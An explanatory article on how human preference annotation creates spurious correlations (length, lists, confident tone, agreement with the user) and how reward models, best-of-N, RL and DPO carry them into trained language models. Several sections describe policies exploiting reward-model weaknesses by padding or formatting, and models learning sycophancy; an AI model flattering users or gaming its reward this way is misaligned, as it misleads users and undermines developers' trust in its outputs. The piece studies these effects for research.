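# Spurious correlations in human preference data: how annotation creates them and why training keeps them

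## How human comparisons become a training signal

To create preference data, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A developer then trains a language model on many thousands of these choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this method is practical because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The choices also contain patterns that nobody intended to teach. For example, people may choose long responses more often than short ones, or bulleted responses more often than plain ones, even where the length or bullets don't improve the answer. A feature is spurious if it predicts the choice in the training data without making the response better.

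Suppose someone asks a chatbot what 350 °F is in Celsius. One response reads "About 177 °C." The other opens with "Absolutely!", gives 177 °C in bold and adds four bullet points: both scales measure temperature, 177 °C is a common oven setting, accuracy matters in baking, and the reader can rely on this figure. The annotator, the person who compares the responses, picks the one with the bullets. The target quality is what the developer wants to improve, which in this example is a correct answer that the reader can use. The two responses are equal in target quality, since both give the right figure and none of the four points makes it more useful. What a model learns from the choice depends on the steps between the annotator's click and the finished model, and those steps discard almost all of the detail described here.

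Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists preference training as one of three methods that developers apply after a model's initial training on large text collections, along with fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. It describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to measure. A style feature such as length, layout or tone is therefore not necessarily a contaminant, and many users do want a list. It becomes a problem when training rewards a list that adds nothing.

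### From choices to scores

OpenAI used the classic version of this procedure to train InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 preference pairs, each consisting of the prompt, two responses and a label for the winner. When evaluating finished models, the team also had annotators note whether a response made up facts or broke an instruction. The training loss for the pairs cannot use such notes, because the only human judgment it takes as input is which response ranked higher.

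The pairs train a reward model. This is usually a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number, a score $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

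The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Training then looks for scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the negative log-likelihood. With $y_w$ for the winning response and $y_l$ for the losing one, averaged over the dataset, that is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

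Suppose the reward model currently gives the bulleted oven answer a score of 1.2 and the plain one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model predicts that 69 annotators in 100 would pick the bulleted answer. The annotator did pick it, so the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37. If the annotator had picked the plain answer, the loss would have been 1.17. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, and the size of each push on the gap equals the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen. Choosing the bulleted answer therefore pushes the gap wider by 0.31, and choosing the plain one pushes it narrower by 0.69. If annotators choose the bulleted answer 69 times in 100, these pushes balance and the gap stays at 0.8.

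A score gap therefore measures how often annotators choose one response over another, expressed in log odds. It reflects target quality only as far as those choices do. The level of the scores is arbitrary, since 6.2 and 5.4 would give the same probability as 1.2 and 0.4. Ouyang and colleagues set the level by convention, shifting the scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

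### From scores to a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The developer draws N responses, scores each of them and keeps the highest-scoring one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the selected response can beat an ordinary draw from the same model at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 94% for N = 16. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that, if no two responses tie, selection multiplies a response's probability by $NQ^{N-1}$, where $Q$ is the share of the model's responses that score no higher. With N = 16, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, while one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Selection therefore favors any feature that raises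 the score, including bullet points.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy and the symbol $\pi$. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average score minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

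The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Liu and colleagues explain that without it the policy may drift far from the starting model and exploit weaknesses in the scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, restate the exact solution, in which each response's starting probability grows or shrinks exponentially with its score:

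$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

For the oven pair, this multiplies the odds of the bulleted answer over the plain one by $e^{0.8/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ the factor is 2.2, the same as the annotators' odds of 69 to 31. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is nearly 3,000. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, used $\beta = 0.05$ for their reinforcement learning. Real training only approximates the exact solution, so these factors are poor forecasts for any given run, but they show how a mild preference among annotators can become something the policy does almost every time.

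### DPO as logistic regression

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues take the exact solution above and solve it for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply to the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, directly:

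$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the reward-model loss again, with log-probability ratios in place of scores.

A simplified policy makes the consequence for style easy to see. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study a log-linear policy, in which $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top \phi(x,y))$. The vector $\phi$ lists the features of a response and $\theta$ holds one weight for each. For two responses to the same prompt, the normalising constant cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, and the logarithm of that ratio is $\theta^\top \Delta\phi$, where $\Delta\phi = \phi(x,y_w) -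 \phi(x,y_l)$ is the difference between the winner's features and the loser's. The reference model contributes $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}^\top \Delta\phi$ in the same way. The DPO loss for one pair shrinks to

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}})^\top \Delta\phi\big)$$

That is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a set of measurements, which here are the feature differences. Liu and colleagues arrive at the same form for a reward model whose score is linear in its features, so the argument below does not depend on the choice between DPO and a reward model.

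One training step on one pair changes the weights by an amount proportional to $\beta\, w\, \Delta\phi$, where $w$ is the probability that the current model gives to the wrong winner. At the start, $w$ is one half. Suppose we describe each response with only two features, whether it is correct and whether it is long. In the oven pair, both responses are correct and only the winner is long, so $\Delta\phi = (0, 1)$. The step therefore increases the weight on length and leaves the weight on correctness unchanged.

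Liu and colleagues give a real pair that looks much less problematic, from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. The losing response is "Jacob Zuma"; the winner names Cyril Ramaphosa in a full sentence and adds advice to check recent sources. The winner probably won because it is correct. But it is also longer, so in the two-feature description $\Delta\phi = (1, 1)$, and the first step raises the weight on length exactly as much as the weight on correctness. Other pairs can undo the increase for length, such as those in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one. The later derivation of the loss's optimum covers how much weight on length remains over a whole dataset.

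The log-linear case is a simplification, because a language model learns its own features and isn't given one for correctness, but the main point holds without it. In both losses, each pair enters only through its label and a difference in scores or log-probabilities. Suppose two datasets have identical prompts, responses and labels, but the annotators of the first liked bullets for their own sake, while in the second the bulleted responses happened to come from a stronger model. The loss is the same for every setting of the weights, so training cannot treat the datasets differently. Any feature that helps predict the label lowers the loss, and no term represents why it does, whether the reason is the annotators' taste, the sample of responses or who judged what.

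### Why held-out accuracy misses the problem

Length correlates with winning if long responses win more often in the data, but it causes winning only if lengthening a response, with everything else held fixed, changes the annotator's choice. The developer also needs to know whether the change makes the response better. A feature can correlate with winning without causing it when a confounder, an outside factor, influences both the feature and the choice. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts who write their own prompts and then judge the responses. Experts ask about niche topics, which draw responses full of jargon, and experts also like jargon, so jargon correlates with being chosen in the pooled data. A developer who concludes that users in general like jargon will give it to people who cannot understand it.

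The usual check on a reward model does not detect spurious preferences that annotators share. This check is held-out accuracy, which measures how often the model gives the higher score to the preferred response in pairs set aside before training. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the remaining one. Accuracy was 72.4% on the annotators whose choices were used in training and 69.6% on the others. Since the annotators agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, the held-out figure looks close to the best achievable. The result is good evidence that the reward model had not merely memorised individual annotators' preferences. But all the groups came from one pool of contractors, so a preference for bullet points shared across the pool would have raised both figures.

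Holding out a random set of pairs catches patterns that exist in the training portion only by chance, but it doesn't catch a spurious feature, because that pattern is stable across both portions. Suppose the bulleted response wins 65% of the pairs in which only one response has bullets. A scorer that relies only on bullets gets about 65% of those pairs right in both the training and held-out portions, whether bullets helped readers or merely pleased annotators.

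Test pairs expose a spurious correlation only if they break it. Moya and colleagues did this with synthetic hotel choices. Price, distance and rating determined the better hotel, but irrelevant details, such as lobby size and renovation year, were correlated with it in the training data. A language model trained with DPO picked the better hotel in 92.25% of test pairs with the same correlation. Its accuracy fell to 74.00% when the researchers suppressed the correlation and to 64.20% when they reversed it. They used an artificial setting because they had to know which details were irrelevant.

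An older experiment extended the test to the behaviour of simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 preference pairs for each of three tasks. They labelled every pair from the true reward, so no annotator's taste could affect the labels. They then trained one set of robots on the reward models' scores and another on the true reward.

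| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success rate, learned scores | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to use the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which falls as the spoon approaches and keeps falling after it passes the head, so the highest scores were for positions behind the patient. The held-out movements also came from the front, so testing on them did not reveal the error. Although robot arms differ greatly from chatbots, optimisation pushes both toward high-scoring behaviour that had few examples in the data.

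Accuracy on pairs from another source is more informative. Malik and colleagues built a benchmark largely from new prompts and checked the responses with methods such as programs that verify whether a response obeyed an instruction. They scored 113 reward models on it, then used each model to pick the best of 16 responses on separate tasks. Benchmark score and task performance correlated at 0.87. The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and the policies were markedly worse when the reward model and the policy were built from different base models. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point to one likely reason for such mismatches. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the current policy writes, and those responses can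 differ substantially from the ones in any benchmark.

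## Deciding which features count as spurious

Moya and colleagues could catch their model relying on lobby size because they had decided beforehand that lobby size has no bearing on whether a hotel is good. A developer with a real preference dataset has to make the same decision about length, lists and tone before measuring anything, because a feature is spurious only relative to a stated target.

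Researchers often skip deciding which features count as spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found that only 12 used a causal definition. Far more papers called correlations spurious because they fail on new data (126) or are irrelevant to the task (104), and some did so because the correlations cause harm (80) or a human wouldn't use them (53). These criteria can lead to different conclusions about answer length. If annotators everywhere like longer answers, the pattern will hold on new data and match how humans judge, but length may still have nothing to do with whether an answer is right. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data itself and more often reflects what the developer or user intends.

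### What the score should track

A developer can aim for what the annotator chose, for what the annotator would choose after informed reflection, or for what is true or useful. Suppose a user says they have flu and asks how many days to take antibiotics. One response praises the plan and suggests seven days, while the other explains that antibiotics don't work on flu. A hurried annotator might choose the first response but would probably switch after learning this fact, so the choice made on reflection would also be the accurate one. The two can differ when a patient who knows all the facts still prefers a gentle summary of a prognosis to a complete one. For a poem, there may be no fact to check, and considered taste is the best target available.

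The annotator's choice is the cheapest target to measure because the labels record it directly. But using it makes anything that sways an annotator legitimate, including flattery. It also leaves open whose choices should count. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Lists to Emojis* that developers usually want to satisfy real users but collect labels from a small group of people. Targeting the choice people would make after careful thought excludes flattery they would disown, but the developer has to pay for time, sources and sometimes expertise to learn what that choice is. A developer can also target truth, which is easy to check in arithmetic but hard to check in career advice.

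Papers on reward models don't always distinguish these targets. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes spurious features as having no causal relation to human labels, and gives length and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) as examples. But if annotators reward flattery, flattery causes their labels, so the examples make sense only if the target is something other than the label. *One Bias After Another* (2026) defines its target more carefully. For school mathematics problems, the stated target is that length should not cause differences in reward between equally correct answers, "not global length neutrality".

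### How length comes to predict the label

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The three origins of a style correlation have different graphs, and an imaginary intervention shows how they differ. The intervention adds sentences to a response that repeat what it already says, and changes nothing else. The target here is a correct answer that the reader can use, so this padding doesn't change target quality, except that the response takes longer to read.

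In a causal diagram of annotator bias, one arrow runs from target quality to the label and another runs directly from length to the label. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the second arrow to represent biased human labels. Padding a response makes annotators more likely to choose it without making it better.

Under sampling correlation, length has no causal effect on the label. Something else affects both length and quality. For example, a stronger model may write answers that are both longer and better. Annotators respond only to quality, so padding a response changes neither its label nor its target quality. Filtering the data can create the same pattern. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get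 that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, horror will correlate with high ratings in the dataset.

In the causal graph for annotator confounding, a trait of the annotator affects both the prompt and the label, and the prompt affects the length of the responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's medical experts fit this graph, with jargon in place of length. Suppose that researchers and casual users label the same number of pairs, but the researchers' questions supply 80% of the pairs with a clear difference in length. Among those pairs, researchers pick the longer response 75% of the time and casual users 40% of the time, so it wins 68% of the pooled pairs. If both groups had judged the same pairs, it would have won 57.5%. The effect of lengthening a response on the label therefore depends on who is judging. Padding improves the response for neither group, but added detail could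 make it better for a researcher and worse for a casual user.

### Sound labels and wrong labels

Sampling correlation can mislead a learner even if every label is right. Suppose annotators always choose the better response, and the longer response is better in 75% of pairs. The reward model judges quality imperfectly: whatever the lengths, its reading of the content identifies the better response 70% of the time. When that reading points to the shorter response, the odds that the longer one is nevertheless better are

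$$\frac{0.75}{0.25} \times \frac{0.30}{0.70} \approx 1.29,$$

which is a probability of 56%. The most accurate rule is therefore to pick the longer response every time. This rule is right in 75% of pairs, whereas reading the content alone would be right in 70%. Now suppose that the policy learns to pad good and bad answers alike, so that length no longer goes with quality. The length rule drops to 50% and reading the content still gives 70%. A learner that could read quality perfectly would have had no use for length in the first place.

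When annotators are biased, some labels are wrong for the target. Analyzing the labels alone can't reveal this, because the same record of wins could arise if longer responses really were better. An experiment in which the same annotators choose padded copies over the originals can show that padding sways them, but not whether it should, which depends on the target. To find the errors, the developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the annotators' choices, such as a fact-check or a test of whether readers could complete their task.

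*Style over Substance* (2026), an audit of human preferences between descriptions of emotion, shows the difficulty in real data. A simple predictor given only which model had written each description scored 65.5, where guessing scores about 50. A language model fine-tuned to judge the text scored 66.5. These scores could arise because some models write better descriptions, which would be a sampling correlation, or because annotators like those models' style. The paper cautions that removing the correlation may also remove legitimate signs of quality.

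### The invariance assumption

Theoretical work often assumes annotator bias away. Moya and colleagues state an invariance assumption: if someone changes the spurious features of a response and keeps its causal features fixed, human preferences stay the same. In symbols, if $y'$ differs from $y$ only in spurious features, then for every alternative $z$

$$P(y' \succ z \mid x) = P(y \succ z \mid x).$$

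A simple test is to set $z = y$, in which case annotators should choose $y'$ over $y$ half the time. If they choose a padded copy more often, they violate the assumption, and a reward model trained on their choices will give padded responses higher scores.

Moya and colleagues' own example breaks the assumption, because it includes annotators who prefer longer or more formal responses "at fixed content quality". Elsewhere they say they call a feature spurious because, by design, it shouldn't determine what the policy does. That reason is about the target, so a safer wording would be that changing a spurious feature alone leaves *target quality* unchanged. This holds under all three origins, but a developer who adopts it can no longer treat the labels as unbiased reports of quality.

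Veitch and colleagues define a similar-sounding condition, counterfactual invariance, but it applies to the model. A predictor meets it if its output stays the same when the irrelevant feature changes. A developer can require this of a reward model even if the annotators don't meet the condition themselves, and later sections cover methods for enforcing it.

The meaning of an experiment's result also depends on which origin of the correlation the experiment reproduces. To study sycophancy, Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right" to the chosen response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected response in the rest. The chosen responses were the correct ones, so the labels were sound and the researchers had created a sampling correlation. Success on this test is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle annotators who reward flattery for its own sake.

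### Is style a distraction or part of the answer?

People who accept that readers enjoy good formatting may still want to remove style effects because they worry that optimisation will amplify this preference. Zhang and colleagues argue that this can happen even if the preference is intrinsic to people, because a policy can add formatting much more easily than it can improve content. Reward models may also exaggerate the preference before any policy is trained on them. *WorldPM* (2025), a large-scale study of preference models, found that human labels correlated with style features but the models' predictions correlated more strongly. The models relied less on style as data and model size increased.

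Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, suggest that style can also distort rankings. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length, headers, bold text and lists to the regression that ranks the models. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini then fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Length had the largest effect of the style features.

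Other people argue that style is part of what makes a response good. Someone following a recipe needs to find the next step quickly, and a numbered list makes that easier than a paragraph with the same words. On this view, a reward model that ignores the numbering misses a real improvement. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's site for collecting preference comparisons, notes that style effects are hard to separate from genuine preference, and that many biases in preference data reflect tendencies in human judgement rather than annotation errors. Even *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a correction for length, leaves open whether the correlation between length and preference should be zero, since users sometimes ask for detail.

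Controlling for style can also remove real differences in quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that step-by-step working on a reasoning question may increase both length and quality, and that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. Arena gives a similar warning about positive tone. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) treats 70 variables as spurious for creative writing, including the density of short paragraphs and the amount of dialogue punctuation. A reader of fiction could reasonably care about both. The paper accepts that these controls change what it measures, because without them a shortcut might explain its result. That is a good reason in a measurement study, but a developer who trained on the controlled scores would be optimizing for something different from the original preferences.

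There is some evidence that correcting for length in training can also do harm. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) studied corrections for length bias. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), it found that two of these, balancing the data by length and splitting the reward into separate length and quality scores, both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators prefer the longer response. These changes are clearly failures if the target is the annotator's choice, but some may be improvements if the annotators were overrating length.

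### The answer depends on the prompt

Much of this dispute comes from asking about a feature without specifying the prompt. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two kinds of feature in text classification. A classifier should ignore the director's name in a film review, because the name is irrelevant to whether the review is positive. The word "not" doesn't determine a sentence's meaning by itself, but a classifier that ignores it will misread many sentences. A numbered list is more like "not", since it helps in a recipe but would be strange in a condolence letter.

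Length works in much the same way. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar sketch a score that depends on the squared distance from an ideal conciseness, with a more concise ideal for summaries than for creative writing. Rewritten for a response of $m$ words, with an ideal length $\gamma_x$ for prompt $x$ and a positive constant $b$, the score is $-b(m-\gamma_x)^2$. The advantage of a response of $m$ words over a shorter one of $n$ words is

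$$b\,(m-n)(2\gamma_x - m - n).$$

The longer of two responses is better exactly when their average length is below the ideal for the prompt. Responses of 300 and 100 words average 200, so the shorter one is better if the prompt calls for an 80-word summary, and the longer one is better if it calls for a 500-word story. A reward model with one fixed, nonzero weight on length must get one of these cases wrong, and a model with a weight of zero can't use length to distinguish the responses in either case.

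A developer can turn this into a short procedure:

1. Write down the target, and whose needs it covers, before calculating any correlations.
2. For each style feature, describe an edit that changes only that feature.
3. For each common type of prompt, decide whether the edit would change target quality. If it would, the feature is a causal driver for those prompts. If it wouldn't, any correlation with the label there is spurious. Where the developer can't tell, the intended users are better judges than the existing labels.
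4. Where the feature is spurious, ask whether the edit would still change annotators' choices. If it would, suspect annotator bias. If it wouldn't, look at how the responses were sampled. If the answer varies between annotators, check who wrote the prompts.

The table shows the results of applying the procedure to six common features, where the target is a correct answer that the person asking can use. The last column is a starting point for investigation, since any of these features can have more than one origin.

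| Feature | Causal driver when | Spurious when | Origin to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The extra words supply detail or reasoning that the user needs | The extra words repeat or pad | Sampling correlation, if stronger models wrote the longer responses |
| Lists | The user must follow steps or compare items | The list breaks up a simple answer or a connected argument | Annotator bias |
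| Jargon | The reader knows the terms and needs their precision | Plain words would convey the same meaning | Annotator confounding, if experts judged answers to their own prompts |
| Citations | The source exists, supports the claim and helps the user check it | The citation is decorative or doesn't support the claim | Annotator bias, if annotators didn't open the sources |
| Confident tone | The evidence is strong and hedging would obscure the answer | The tone exceeds the evidence | Annotator bias, if annotators couldn't check the facts |
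| Agreement with the user | The user has stated a taste or requirement that the response should respect | The response endorses a factual mistake or adds empty praise | Annotator bias, especially if users judged replies to their own opinions |

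## Checking how annotators' judgements let style into the labels

A developer can rarely tell from the labels alone whether annotator bias caused a style correlation, but can usually find out how much time the annotators had, what they could look up and what guidelines they were given. These conditions affect which style features are likely to sway their choices.

### Too little time to check

Checking a fact takes much longer than noticing that an answer is fluent or neatly laid out. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.60 to check a pair of responses for errors and told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so the typical annotator finished a pair in under three minutes. In that time they had to read the prompt and both responses, look up any claims and answer questions about at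 least seven kinds of error.

A separate group gave the same responses an overall score from 1 to 5, and the researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered that score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less. Annotators also agreed with one another more about refusals (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64). Factual errors are harder to spot than refusals, since a false date looks just like a true one.

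Asking about facts separately doesn't fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues included some responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant, but there was no reason for them to contain more false statements. Annotators still marked more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of a response, which then influences their answers to more specific questions. If so, good layout could raise a response's rating for accuracy as well as for presentation.

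More time helps only annotators who know the subject. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset built by people and language models together, notes that human annotators may lack expertise in some kinds of mathematics and coding. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter protocol than most. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and software engineering experience to judge code. They could search the web but not use a language model, and they had to justify each choice in a sentence or two.

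### Confident tone and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues also varied the style of responses directly. They gave five language models hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use short, simple words, or to use long words and technical terms. Annotators judged 1,500 responses, including some written without a style instruction. One group scored overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

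Telling a model to sound cautious can also change what it claims, so the researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rate for each style. The table gives the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Style instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Low assertiveness | 7.1% | 12.5% |
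| High assertiveness | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Low complexity | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| High complexity | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found fewer errors in the assertive responses than in the cautious ones, but the researchers found about twice as many in the assertive responses as in the cautious ones. The researchers' error rate was eleven times the crowdworkers' for assertive responses and less than twice the crowdworkers' for cautious ones. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' judgements would learn to associate assertiveness with accuracy, although the assertive responses were less accurate.

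Complexity, by contrast, barely changed crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors, and the researchers found fewer errors in the complex responses than in the simple ones. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that annotators take complex language as a sign of truth. Complexity did seem to make repetition harder to notice. The researchers found repetition in 15.2% of the complex responses, while crowdworkers found it in only 3.2%. Ratings of complexity also correlated with overall quality at 0.53, compared with 0.68 for assertiveness, but both figures could be sampling correlations.

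The contrast between assertive and cautious responses is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If the 300 checked responses were spread evenly over the five styles, each of the researchers' percentages is based on only about 60 responses. The researchers also concede that their own ratings may not be fully unbiased. And the cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may have made their errors easier for crowdworkers to find, regardless of tone.

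Hosking and colleagues knew of no earlier work on this effect in model evaluation, and theirs appears to be the first controlled demonstration. Later work suggests that the bias is mainly a dislike of hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that expressions of certainty in preference datasets were slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), but that annotators penalised expressions of doubt. A reward model in the same paper gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added certainty 0.82 and statements with added doubt −1.86. A dislike of hedging also fits Hosking and colleagues' quality ratings, in which assertive responses did slightly better than ordinary ones and cautious responses did worst.

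Hedging is useful when an answer might be wrong. *One Bias After Another* proposes that a reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong one. In its tests, reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), an experiment with edited responses described in a later section, reward models also favoured jargon and vague statements more than people did.

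### Agreement with the user

People seem to like responses that agree with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which users rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and put more trust in the models that wrote them. But annotators often judge responses to someone else's opinion, so these experiments don't establish that annotators prefer responses that agree with the user when they label preference data.

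In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers for Anthropic chose the more helpful response. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness and whether a response matched the user's beliefs, and the researchers used logistic regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

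They also tested annotators directly with 266 prompts in which a user stated a misconception. Crowdworkers chose between a response that corrected the user, with an explanation, and one that agreed convincingly. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that were harder to recognise as false. The test was demanding because the researchers had used a preference model to select each agreeable response as the best of 4,096, and the crowdworkers couldn't look anything up. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so their mistakes probably came more from persuasion and missing knowledge than from a wish to hear their own views confirmed.

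In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) try to separate sycophancy from agreement with a user who is right. They had a language model judge whether each claim by a user was valid and how far each response supported it. In a test on 299 responses, the model's verdicts about inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. The researchers applied this method to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment (a dataset from annotators in five countries). The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

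| Dataset | All pairs | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The two papers found effects of nearly the same size. In HH-RLHF, the winning response was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, with no difference in the rest. Among the pairs that differed, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time. The largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any feature was 6 percentage points, which would give a win rate of 56% with the other features held equal.

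They differ more on what the effect means. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that their results weaken the theory that human feedback teaches models to flatter, because the preference for agreement is often largest where agreement is appropriate. This pattern holds well in Community Alignment and fairly well in HH-RLHF. But in Chatbot Arena, of the kinds of claim they list, the preference is largest for invalid moral and interpersonal claims. A developer who trains on those votes should expect them to reward siding with the user in a personal dispute, even when the user is in the wrong.

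Differences in protocol may explain some of the variation. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers imagined that they had written the requests, while Chatbot Arena's voters judged replies to their own prompts. Community Alignment recruited its annotators for a study of diverse values. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and claims, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the protocol.

### Guidelines that leave the criteria open

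Annotators may also disagree about what the question means. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Someone who always reads the word the same way will answer repeated questions consistently, so a consistency check won't reveal the problem. The pooled labels will depend on how many annotators hold each reading. The style that wins may depend on this too, because annotators looking for information favour detail and those looking for support favour warmth.

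More specific guidelines can reduce this variation, but they can also add a style preference to the labels. Wang and colleagues asked annotators of code to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established coding styles, so comments directly influence the labels. This is appropriate if the target is code that other people can read, but it is an annotation artefact if the target is only code that runs correctly.

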